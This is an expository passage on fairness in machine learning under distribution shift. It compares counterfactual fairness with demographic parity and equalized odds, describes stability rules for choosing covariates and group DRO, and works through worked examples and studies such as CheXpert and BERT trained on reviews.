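Two groups of 1,000 people illustrate all three cases. Half of each group has W = 1 and half has W = 0. In both groups, 40% of people with W = 1 have the outcome, as do 10% of those with W = 0. A predictor flags everyone with W = 1, so it is counterfactually fair. We then distort group 0's records in one of three ways. Each cell gives the figure for group 0, then for group 1.

| Distortion in group 0 | Flagged | Flagged among Y = 1 | Flagged among Y = 0 | Y = 1 among the flagged |
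|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the outcomes go unrecorded | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 46%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Half of the people with the outcome are missing | 46%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 40%, 40% | 25%, 40% |
| Half of the people with W = 1 are missing | 33%, 50% | 67%, 80% | 25%, 40% | 40%, 40% |

The predictor and the people are the same throughout, but the distortion leaves parity unchanged in the first row, equalized odds in the second and calibration in the third. An auditor who checked demographic parity on the bank's customers would see flag rates of 33% and 50% and might wrongly accuse the bank.

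The equivalence with calibration is less general than Anthis and Veitch state. A coin flip is counterfactually fair, but in the last row 20% of group 0's records and 25% of group 1's show the outcome. The people flagged by a coin would have the same outcome rates, so the coin is not calibrated. Calibration follows only if the prediction retains everything that W reveals about Y. The other two equivalences don't have this problem, because if W is independent of A, either unconditionally or given Y, so is any function of W.

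A dataset may also have several defects at once. If the police under-record offences in one group and the dataset omits some recorded offenders in the other group, a fair predictor will generally satisfy none of the three measures.

Anthis and Veitch assume that A has no common causes with X or Y and that the association between A and Y is purely spurious. The second assumption is demanding for lending, where race may affect income and income may affect default. Faithfulness matters most in applying the result, because Anthis and Veitch propose using methods that enforce group measures to achieve counterfactual fairness. A model trained to satisfy parity may do so by offsetting one influence of race with another, which faithfulness rules out. The equivalence is more believable when a model satisfies parity without being trained to.

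### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim a much broader equivalence, which they support with two theorems.

They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of A. Under this assumption, the predictions can differ between groups only if changing A changes them, which counterfactual fairness rules out.

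To prove the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies demographic parity. They define the background variable U as the output of Ŷ′, and define a new predictor that returns U. Since Ŷ′ satisfies parity, U is independent of A, as a background variable should be in their account. Changing A does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in the model they have built. It makes the same predictions as Ŷ′.

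Silva accepts the first theorem for simple graphs but rejects the second. In Silva's view, the proof treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. The original method bases background variables on knowledge of the field, and a predictor's output does not supply that knowledge.

An extreme case supports this objection. Suppose a lender approves the most reliable half of one group and a random half of the other. This satisfies demographic parity, and the construction would define each applicant's background as whether they were approved. Yet a very reliable applicant from the first group would have had only an even chance of approval in the second.

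Silva's own counterexample doesn't need such a perverse lender. Give each person two potential test scores, X₀ and X₁, one for each group, and let both follow normal distributions. The predictor measures how far a person's actual score lies above the average for their group, in standard deviations:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

Here μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of scores in the person's group. Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between X₀ and X₁. Among people with Ŷ = 2, the predictions they would have received in the other group average 2ρ, with a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, those predictions are all 2, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, they average 1 with a variance of 0.75, and it is not.

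No dataset contains both scores for the same person, so no dataset reveals ρ. A randomized experiment on A would not help, since each participant would still have only one score. This problem is easy to miss in the equation X = A + U, which assumes that a person has the same U in both groups and so sets ρ to 1. Under that equation, a linear score that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair. Silva therefore describes the true result as conditional on strong causal assumptions, under which demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness.

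Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a fixed causal model, so they and Silva agree on that point. They say they consider a different setting, in which they start with only a predictor and may choose the model. The disagreement is therefore about who chooses the model. If the analyst may invent one to suit the predictor, the two criteria coincide, but counterfactual fairness then adds nothing to parity. Silva's argument is stronger, because the criterion was meant to describe how race affects people's lives, and an analyst can't change that by renaming a score.

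The claim that fairness implies parity also has limits, which Kusner and colleagues had stated in the supplement to their original paper. Their lemma requires that A and X determine every background variable the predictor uses, and that every recorded variable it uses be independent of A given those background variables. The lender that flags people by region fails the second requirement. The employment example fails the first, because the lender cannot tell whether an unemployed applicant is qualified. In that example, the estimated scores average 0.6 in both groups, but 40% of the disfavoured group and 60% of the favoured group score 1.

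The lemma can be used to check the causal model. If the model implies that residuals are independent of race but they are dependent in the data, the model is wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter found such a dependence in the residuals of the law-school model.

### Parity among people with the same ability

Generali Lince and colleagues found an equivalence in 2026 that does not require an analyst to invent the background variable after the fact. They show that, in their setting, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among people with the same latent ability V:

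P(Ŷ | V=v, A=a) = P(Ŷ | V=v, A=a′) for every v.

In this setting, V is independent of A, the analyst can calculate V exactly from X and A, and the counterfactual keeps a person's V but redraws the other chance influences on X. The proof begins with the value v calculated from a person's records. Setting A to a and redrawing X gives the distribution of covariates among people in group a with ability v, and hence their distribution of predictions. Setting A to a′ gives the corresponding distributions for group a′. Counterfactual fairness requires the two distributions of predictions to be equal, which is the condition above.

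Since V is independent of A, averaging over V turns this condition into ordinary demographic parity, but parity overall does not imply parity at each ability. Generali Lince and colleagues simulate data in which A is −1 or 1, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and X = A × V plus a random error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Higher ability therefore raises X in group 1 and lowers it in group −1. A score equal to X in group 1 and X + 1 in group −1 has the same distribution in both groups, but people with V = 0.9 would average 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group −1. The score A × X satisfies the stricter condition because it equals V plus an error with the same distribution in both groups.

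This supports Silva's conclusion that ordinary parity is not enough, while offering something an analyst can measure. It avoids the unknown correlation ρ by defining the counterfactual so that the chance influences are redrawn, which makes a person's two potential values of X independent once V is fixed. Someone who thinks a true counterfactual should preserve those influences will not accept the equivalence. The test also requires values of V, which come from a causal model. Generali Lince and colleagues concede that predictions that satisfy the condition may still be biased if the estimated ability still reflects the protected attribute.

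## Which covariates should a predictor use if the population may change?

A lender opening in a new city may only want its predictions to stay accurate. It has repayment records from the old city but none yet from the new one, so it needs inputs whose relation to default is the same in both. Which inputs qualify depends on how the cities differ.

"Demographic shift" can refer to several such differences. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, uses it only for a change in how common each protected group is. The broader sense also covers changes in how group membership relates to the covariates or the outcome.

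We show a change on a causal graph by adding a node C for the context, which here is the city. An arrow from C to a variable means that the variable's equation or background variables may differ between cities. A variable with no arrow from C depends on its direct causes in the same way in every city.

### When only the mix of groups changes

In the simplest case, the only arrow from C runs to A. Suppose that among applicants with a given income, the risk of default is 0.1 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. A predictor that leaves out A must give all these applicants the same estimate, an average of the two risks weighted by the groups' shares at that income. The insurance price that leaves out gender is the same kind of average.

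If the two groups have equal shares among these applicants in the old city, a predictor that omits A gives an estimate of 0.2. If group 1 makes up 80% of these applicants in the new city, the correct average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. For every 1,000 such applicants, the lender expects 200 defaults and gets 260, although the risk within each group has not changed. A predictor that uses A stays correct because it gives separate estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 for the two groups.

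If incomes within each group stay the same, a rise in group 1's overall share from 50% to 80% is enough to produce this change. The shares at this income could also change while the overall mix stays the same, for example because employers in the new city pay group 1 less.

Using A doesn't always help. If race affects default only through income, both groups have the same risk at a given income, so a change in the mix of groups doesn't matter. It also matters little when the other covariates almost reveal A, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* notes, because the predictor can then give each group nearly its own estimate. A lender with enough proxies for race is therefore protected against such a change nearly as well as one that uses race openly.

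### The stability rule

The general rule is to choose inputs for which the relation between the inputs and the outcome does not depend on what changes:

Y ⊥ C given the inputs.

If this holds, the probability of default for applicants with given inputs is the same in both cities, so the lender can learn it in one and use it in the other. The size of the change doesn't matter, as long as the old records include the kinds of applicants who appear in the new city. The predictor's average loss may still change, because the new city may have more applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict. Risk invariance, which requires the same expected loss everywhere, is therefore a separate condition, and so is keeping a fairness measure the same.

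The analyst can check the rule on the graph, using the path-blocking rules that Veitch and colleagues applied to fairness.

1. Draw an arrow from C to every variable whose equation or background variables may change.
2. List all the paths between C and Y, whichever way their arrows point.
3. Check whether the inputs block each path. Including a descendant of a collider can open a path, just as including the collider itself can.
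4. Accept the inputs if they block every path.

*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) proves that inputs passing such a test give a stable prediction, provided the outcome's equation does not change.

The table applies the test to the main kinds of demographic shift. A affects both X and Y in the first four rows. X affects Y, except in the fourth row, where Y affects X.

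| What changes | Arrows | Example | Inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups | C→A | More applicants belong to group 1 | A, with or without X |
| Covariates within groups | C→X | Employers pay group 1 less | X and A together |
| Outcome rates within groups | C→Y | A recession raises one group's risk at every income | None |
| How the outcome shows itself in each group | Y→X←C | A disease produces different symptoms | A, but not X |
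| Association of A with Y through a common cause | A←cause→Y, C→cause | More families come from a poor region | The common cause, if recorded |
| Association of A with Y through sampling | A→selection←Y, C→selection | The records omit more of one group's defaulters | None |

In the second row, X alone fails even though A has not changed. X is a collider on the path C→X←A→Y, so among applicants with the same income, the city predicts group membership and hence risk. Adding A blocks this path.

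A predictor that fails the test can sometimes still be useful. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital where outcome rates change within demographic groups. If patients with the disease still look the same as before, and so do patients without it, the hospital can correct its predictions once it knows the new rates. For example, if the disease rate in a group rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of having it go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4. The hospital therefore multiplies the odds for each patient in that group by 2.25, and a predicted risk of 30% becomes 49%.

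A change in how the disease manifests is harder to correct. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this manifestation shift and warns that correcting it requires strong assumptions about how the appearance differs. It distinguishes this from acquisition shift, in which the disease manifests in the same way but the scanner or imaging protocol changes.

### Choosing stable features

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a clinic predicts flu from age group, which is the protected attribute, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Age and exposure affect the risk of flu, and flu raises temperature. Clinics differ in the ages of their patients and in how well they measure temperature, so the causal graph has arrows from C, the variable for the clinic, to age group and temperature.

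Temperature is a collider between C and flu, so the clinic has to drop it, although it's a useful symptom. Age must stay because it blocks the path from C through age to flu. The predictor that uses only age and exposure passes the test. In simulations, its accuracy held steady as the differences between clinics grew, while the accuracy of a predictor that used all three inputs fell.

To automate the choice, Singh and colleagues fit a predictor to every subset of the covariates and rank the subsets by error on the original data. They then choose the first subset in the ranking that passes the graphical test and meets a further condition for fairness. Each additional covariate doubles the number of subsets, so 20 covariates give more than a million. Starting from the direct causes of Y takes less computation, and these pass the graphical test if the graph is right and C does not affect Y directly.

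This approach minimizes the worst-case error across all populations that share the same relation between the chosen inputs and the outcome. But the clinic cannot verify that a new population shares this relation without outcome data from that population.

An analyst who has some data from the new setting can test for arrows from C. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tests each variable by reweighting the records so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution in both settings. If the variable still differs between settings, that suggests an arrow from C. The paper applies this test to a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, trained on American patients and tested on Colombian ones. The two groups differed in age, in the frequency of three conditions among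 people of the same age and sex, and in the photographs of the same conditions. Since C affected the outcome directly, no choice of covariates would have passed.

### Using a covariate without its unstable part

Dropping a covariate also discards any stable information it carries. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the hospital hasn't recorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policies differ between hospitals, so the causal graph has an arrow from C, the variable for the hospital, to aspirin.

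Aspirin is a collider on the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← C, and pain is a descendant of aspirin. Including either as an input opens the path, so the only stable set of inputs is the empty set. A predictor with no inputs assigns every patient the average risk.

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead remove the arrows into aspirin, a method they call graph surgery. They predict from P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)), which in this graph is proportional to

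P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, 40% and 5% do. The estimated probability of cancer is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% for a patient who has pain and takes no aspirin, and 47% for one who has pain despite taking aspirin. The calculation accounts for aspirin's effect on pain but does not use prescriptions as evidence about smoking, so it does not depend on the prescribing policy.

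Graph surgery can produce a stable prediction even if C affects the outcome directly, by also dropping the factor P(cancer). But this treats cancer as equally likely to be present or absent before the doctor considers the symptoms. The first patient's estimate would rise from 31% to 80%, which is too high wherever cancer is uncommon. Stability is therefore not a sufficient reason to use a prediction.

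### Do stable features predict better in practice?

The benefit depends on how large the change is. In simulations of the aspirin example, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that an ordinary regression on all the covariates did best when prescribing policies were close to those in the training data. Its error grew quickly as the policies diverged, whereas graph surgery's stayed roughly constant. They also predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, testing on a season left out of the training data. Graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests, but ordinary regression beat it in four. They did not know the true graph for the bicycle data, so these results depend on their assumptions about it as well as on the method.

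Broader evidence is less favourable to using only causes of the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt covering 16 tabular datasets. Models that used all the covariates did better than models restricted to causes, in both the original populations and new ones.

Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden common causes of X and Y whose distribution changes. There may then be no stable set of recorded covariates, but a set that carries information about the hidden cause can reduce the error. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise attributes changes in the relation between covariates and outcome to missing variables and hidden confounders, and describes such changes as common in tabular data.

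The protected attribute can itself carry such information. In the earlier example of rich and poor regions, the default rate is 10% for poor-region families, 4% for rich-region families and 7% overall. Suppose the lender has not recorded region, and 75% of applicants in the new city come from poor-region families, which raises the default rate to 8.5%. A predictor with no inputs still gives 7%. One that uses race gives 8.8% for group 0 and 5.2% for group 1, and its average prediction rises to 7.5% because group 0 is now larger. Race fails the stability test here, but using it brings the average prediction closer to the truth. If the lender recorded region, it could predict correctly without race.

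*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons why ordinary training often performs better. Analysts usually cannot identify the stable covariates from the available data, and those covariates may predict weakly in the target population. In the paper's skin-cancer example, the causes of the disease are stable inputs. Adding a symptom that looks the same in both populations would improve the predictions, but the analyst may not know which symptoms those are.

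A few outcomes from the new population can help to choose between candidate sets of covariates. In the linear models that Kostin and colleagues studied, the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very unlike the old one. If the shift is small, a lender has more reason to keep all its permitted covariates.

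### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, needs no causal graph. The analyst divides the training records into groups and chooses the predictor f whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

min over f of max over groups g of E[loss of f in group g].

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all records, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO instead minimizes the highest group loss. If nothing changes within the groups, this limits the loss for every possible future mix of them, because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the highest one. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, because doctors may order different tests in future.

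In the changing-mix example, a group with risk r that receives prediction p has an expected squared error of r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The rows below compare two predictions for applicants at that income when the predictor cannot use A.

| Prediction for everyone | Loss in group 0 | Loss in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary training, equal shares) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 (group DRO) | 0.13 | 0.21 |

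Group DRO chooses 0.3, which is correct for group 1 but three times the rate for group 0. Group 1's outcomes are harder to predict, so its loss is higher than group 0's at either prediction, and group DRO minimizes only the higher loss. If the groups are equal in size, the lender expects 300 defaults per 1,000 applicants and gets 200. A low worst-case loss therefore doesn't guarantee that predictions are correct on average or that the groups have equal losses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about groups whose labels contain unequal amounts of noise.

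If the predictor could use A, it would predict each group's risk separately and minimize both groups' losses at once. Group DRO matters most when a predictor cannot use A or is too simple to fit each group well.

The definition of the groups determines which changes the method covers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues defined a group for each combination of attribute value and outcome, which also covers changes in the association between the two (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). One task was to predict from photographs whether celebrities had blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

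| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Group DRO made no difference at first because the network had fitted the training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so the method had nothing to rebalance, yet the network still did badly on new photographs of the worst group. Stopping training early or strongly penalizing large weights prevented this close fit. The guarantee therefore applies to groups as a whole, and a model can do well on a small group's training records without doing well on its other members.

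Existing methods may also fail to protect against changes within groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on images whose distribution had changed within each group, and two earlier methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy on coloured digits. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this by also training against the worst plausible distribution within each group, which requires the analyst to decide how large a change is plausible.

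Group DRO doesn't solve the problem of hidden common causes either. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rose with X within every environment, but a regression on the combined data gave a negative slope. Group DRO behaved similarly.

### What performance gaps between groups can show

Researchers often measure a model's performance separately in each group, which they call disaggregated evaluation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups. The analysis assumes that accurate prediction for every group is the goal.

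Suppose that in both groups, 5% of applicants with steady jobs default, as do 40% of applicants without them. If the lender must predict either default or repayment, it is most accurate when it predicts that everyone repays. If half of group 0 and 90% of group 1 have steady jobs, this prediction is right for 77.5% of group 0 and 91.5% of group 1. No predictor that uses only job status could be more accurate for either group, so the gap in accuracy is not evidence of a badly fitted model.

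To test whether a covariate explains a gap, the study reweights the whole population to match one group's distribution of that covariate. If the lender weights all applicants so that half have steady jobs, accuracy is 77.5%, the same as in group 0, so employment explains the gap. But a terrible model that predicted default for everyone would also pass this check, because its accuracy would depend only on employment too.

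The study classifies differences between groups much as others classify differences between populations.

| Difference between groups | What the groups share | Does A add information to X? | What explains a performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk at a given X | No | X, if the model leaves out A |
| Outcome shift | Distribution of X | Yes | The score, if the model uses A and is the best possible |
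| Label shift | Distribution of X among people with the same outcome | Yes | The outcome, if the model leaves out A |
| Presentation shift | Outcome rate | Yes | The score, if the model uses A and is the best possible |

A complex shift combines the first two rows or the last two. The answers in the third column assume that X does not already reveal A.

Presentation shift is especially relevant to medicine. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) notes that a disease may be harder to detect in one group for biological reasons, so a performance gap on its own is weak evidence of bias. Because it may not be possible to tell from the records alone what causes the gap, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every measure of bias rests on causal assumptions.

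Selection makes evaluation even harder, because equal accuracy among the people a lender approved doesn't guarantee equal accuracy among all applicants. The best predictor for the selected records carries over to the full population if its inputs block every path between selection and the outcome. This is the stability rule with selection in place of C.

Comparing models with and without A is a practical way to check whether group membership adds information. When the study did this with Californian census data, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000. Leaving out race and ethnicity is therefore riskier for the insurance model than for the income model if the mix of groups changes.

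## When is the fair predictor also the robust one?

The fair predictor is also the robust one when the association between A and Y is purely spurious and the populations differ only in that association. In that case, the part of the covariates that A does not affect, W, is the only part that carries information about Y once A is known. The rest of X helps to predict Y only by revealing A, so it becomes misleading when the association changes.

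Suppose a hospital detects a disease from scans, and half of its patients have the disease. A shadow, W, appears on the scans of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, whatever their group. The scan also shows the patient's group, A, which has no effect on the disease. But in the training records, group 1 makes up 90% of the patients with the disease and 10% of the others, because of how the hospital collected the scans. The most accurate classifier for these records ignores the shadow and predicts disease for everyone in group 1. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only the shadow.

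| Group 1's share of patients with the disease, and group 0's share of those without it | Accuracy using the shadow | Accuracy using the group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% |

The classifier that uses the shadow is counterfactually fair, because changing a patient's group would not change the shadow. It is 10 points less accurate on the training population and becomes the more accurate choice only where the share falls below 80%.

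Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that such a gain is impossible if the population stays the same between training and testing. They study methods that remove information about A from a neural network's internal representation of X. Such a method is effective if it removes information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if the network loses nothing that helps it predict Y in the test population. Ordinary training uses information about A only if it helps predict Y in the training population. If the test population is the same, that information helps there too, so removing it does harm. Jones and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier comparisons on unchanged populations found no consistent benefit from these methods.

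Three papers prove versions, some stronger than others, of the claim that a fair predictor does well when the association changes. Veitch and colleagues prove it for counterfactual fairness across many populations, and Anthis and Veitch prove it for counterfactual fairness in one unbiased population. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, prove it for equalized odds.

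| Source | Guarantee | Compared with | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | The best fair predictor in training remains the best fair predictor | Other counterfactually fair predictors | Each population with the same causal structure and the same overall distribution of Y |
| Veitch and colleagues, under stricter conditions | The best fair predictor has the lowest worst-case loss | All predictors | The worst of those populations |
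| Makar and D'Amour | Equalized odds keeps the loss constant, and the best predictor with a constant loss satisfies equalized odds | Other predictors with a constant loss | Anti-causal populations that differ only in the association between A and Y |
| Anthis and Veitch | The best fair predictor in training is the most accurate | All predictors | One population without selection |

### The best fair predictor in every compatible population

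Veitch and colleagues call two populations causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same overall distribution of Y. The populations may differ in the distribution of a common cause of A and Y, or in how selection depends on A and Y.

A counterfactually fair predictor can use only W. For squared error, the best one is therefore E[Y | W], the average outcome among people with the same W. To prove that it remains the best fair predictor, it is enough to show that this average is the same in every compatible population. In anti-causal data, the proof uses Bayes' rule:

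P(Y | W) is proportional to P(W | Y) × P(Y).

Among people with the same outcome, W does not depend on the common cause or on selection, so the first factor stays the same. The second factor stays the same by the definition of compatibility. In the hospital example, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of disease no matter how strongly group and disease are associated.

The theorem applies only when P(Y) stays the same. If the disease rate fell from 50% to 20%, a patient with the shadow would have only a 50% chance of disease, and the prediction of 80% would be fair but wrong. The theorem therefore does not cover a lender that moves to a city with a higher overall default rate.

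In causal data, the theorem also requires the association to be purely spurious. If selection is its only source, the same proof works. If it comes from a common cause U, the effects of W and U on the outcome must also add up:

Y = g(W) + h(U) + noise.

A change in the distribution of U could then only shift every prediction by the same amount, and that amount must be zero because the average of Y stays the same.

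Without this additive form, the relation between W and Y can change. Suppose that thrift, which race does not affect, lowers the risk of default from 25% to 5% in one region but makes no difference in another, where everyone's risk is 15%. Region also influences group membership, and half of the applicants in each region are thrifty. If the training records come equally from both regions, thrifty applicants default 10% of the time and the others 20%. In a new population drawn only from the second region, both rates are 15%, so the old predictions are wrong even though the overall default rate has not changed.

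The theorem compares fair predictors only with one another, so an unfair predictor might still be better in every population. Veitch and colleagues give an example, which we can read as a medical test that is positive only for people in group 1 who have a disease. If the test is the only covariate, a fair predictor must give everyone the average risk. But in any population, a positive result proves that the person has the disease, so a predictor that uses the test always does better.

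A purely spurious association rules out such cases. The best fair predictor is then minimax, meaning that no other predictor has a lower loss in its worst compatible population. If another predictor has a lower training loss because it uses traces of A, it must have a lower loss for some combination of A and Y, such as group 1 patients with the disease. But selection could produce a compatible population in which many of those patients are replaced by group 1 patients without the disease, and the other predictor would have a higher loss there than the fair one. This proof requires overlap, meaning that any group containing people with one outcome must also contain people with another.

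A minimax predictor protects against the worst case, which may be unlikely. A hospital that expected the share in the first table to stay between 85% and 95% would make fewer mistakes by using the patient's group.

### Matching the penalty to the graph

W is usually not recorded as a separate variable, and nobody can separate it by hand from the rest of a text or image. Veitch and colleagues therefore train a model on all of X and add a penalty to its loss. A marginal penalty grows with the overall difference between the groups' predictions, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. A conditional penalty compares the groups separately at each outcome, which pushes the model towards equalized odds. Given the independences described earlier, the conditional penalty is the right one for anti-causal data, and the marginal penalty is the right one for causal data with a common cause.

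They tested the penalties on BERT, a language model that they trained further for each task. In these experiments A is a feature of the text rather than a protected attribute. In the first, the model had to predict from the text of Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery whether the rating was high. This task is anti-causal, since reviewers write the text to explain their rating. They assigned each review a random value of A and marked it in the text by adding one of two suffixes to common words such as "the". They then sampled the training reviews so that A matched the rating 30% of the time.

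Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual, which is rarely available in fairness research. At best, the swap changed 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty could also make predicted probabilities insensitive to the swap, but only with very low accuracy.

The second experiment used a real feature, whether the review was favourable. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers would vote the review helpful. In the anti-causal task, it predicted the product's category (clothing or not), which influences what reviewers write. In training, the outcome was positive for 30% of favourable reviews and 70% of unfavourable ones. The researchers then varied this association in the test data, keeping the overall outcome rate the same.

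Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association reversed. In the causal task, it was worse than chance when 80% of favourable reviews had the positive outcome. The penalty that matched the graph gave the most stable accuracy in each task, with slightly lower accuracy in the training population. The researchers also swapped favourable and unfavourable adjectives. The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to this change, but in the anti-causal task the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did, so enforcing the wrong fairness measure can make predictions less robust than ignoring fairness.

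The causal task only loosely imitates a common cause. The researchers created the association by setting different vote thresholds for favourable and unfavourable reviews, so A directly affected the recorded outcome, as in measurement error. Demographic parity is also the appropriate measure for measurement error, so the penalty was still the right choice.

The third experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote each second sentence to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. They often used words such as "not" in contradictions, which a model can learn to rely on. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the combination of label and negation with the lowest accuracy, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional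 penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

### Why equalized odds keeps the loss constant

Makar and D'Amour reach a similar conclusion without counterfactuals, so they don't need to say what it would mean to change a patient's sex. They consider anti-causal populations that differ only in P(A | Y), the mix of groups among people with each outcome. Let L(a, y) be the predictor's expected loss among people with A=a and Y=y. The overall loss is

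Σ_y P(Y=y) × [P(A=0 | Y=y) × L(0, y) + P(A=1 | Y=y) × L(1, y)].

Under equalized odds, predictions have the same distribution in both groups at each outcome, so L(0, y) = L(1, y). The mix of groups then does not affect the sum, and the predictor is risk-invariant. In the hospital example, the classifier that uses the shadow is wrong for 20% of the patients in every combination of group and outcome, so its overall error is always 20%. The classifier that uses the group is always right for two combinations and always wrong for the other two.

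The converse holds for yes-or-no predictions if the loss is the error rate, but not for predicted probabilities. Suppose everyone with the disease in group 0 receives a prediction of 0.5, while in group 1 three quarters of those with the disease receive 1 and the rest receive 0. The average squared error among people with the disease is 0.25 in both groups, so the loss could be the same in every population even though equalized odds does not hold.

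A coin flip also has a constant loss, so risk invariance alone does not make a predictor useful. Makar and D'Amour show that the best risk-invariant predictor is E[Y | W], and that it satisfies equalized odds. In the population where A and Y are independent, A does not help predict Y, so E[Y | W] is the most accurate of all predictors. Because a risk-invariant predictor has the same loss in every population, no other risk-invariant predictor can have a lower loss than E[Y | W] in any of them. Requiring equalized odds therefore reduces accuracy in the training population, but it does not rule out the predictor with the lowest constant loss.

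The second result requires that the disease leave a trace W that the model can recover from the image and that looks the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour consider this plausible for pneumonia in men and women. They would not assume it for heart conditions in children and adults, because these conditions produce very different electrocardiograms in the two groups.

### The chest X-ray study

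Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They used 21,232 studies from patients who definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings, and held out 30% for testing. By leaving many healthy women out of the training data, they made women 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. Since 30% of training patients had pneumonia, the pneumonia rate was 79% among women and about 5% among men.

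They then created six test populations with the same overall rate of pneumonia. Women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the patients with pneumonia, and men made up the same share of the healthy patients. The table compares four ways of training the same type of neural network by their AUC, which measures how well a network ranks patients with pneumonia above healthy ones.

| Training method | How it treats sex | Result |
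|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No restriction | Highest AUC in the training population, but a rapid decline as the association weakened or reversed |
| Marginal penalty | Pushes towards demographic parity | The model relied on sex in the opposite direction |
| Conditional penalty | Pushes towards equalized odds | Less reliance on sex than with ordinary training, but some remained |
| Weighted penalty | Reweights patients so that sex and pneumonia are independent, then penalizes differences between the sexes | Lower AUC in the training population than the ordinary and conditional methods, but the best in the populations least like it |

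As the theory predicts, the loss varied less for methods that came closer to equalized odds. The marginal penalty came closer to demographic parity than the weighted penalty did, but its loss varied more.

In theory, the conditional and weighted penalties both lead to the best risk-invariant predictor. The conditional penalty did worse because it divides each small batch of training images by outcome. A batch of 64 contained on average about 19 patients with pneumonia, only two of them men, which is too few to compare the sexes reliably. The weighted penalty uses the whole batch, but among patients with pneumonia it gives each man about 17 times as much weight as each woman. If sex and pneumonia were more strongly associated, these weights could make training unstable too. Makar and D'Amour recommend comparing the size of the conditional penalty on training and validation data, and switching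 to the weighted penalty if its size differs greatly between them.

The researchers created the association by sampling, so the test populations differed in exactly the way the theorem allows. The study therefore shows that the methods can work when the assumptions hold, but not that real hospitals differ only in this way.

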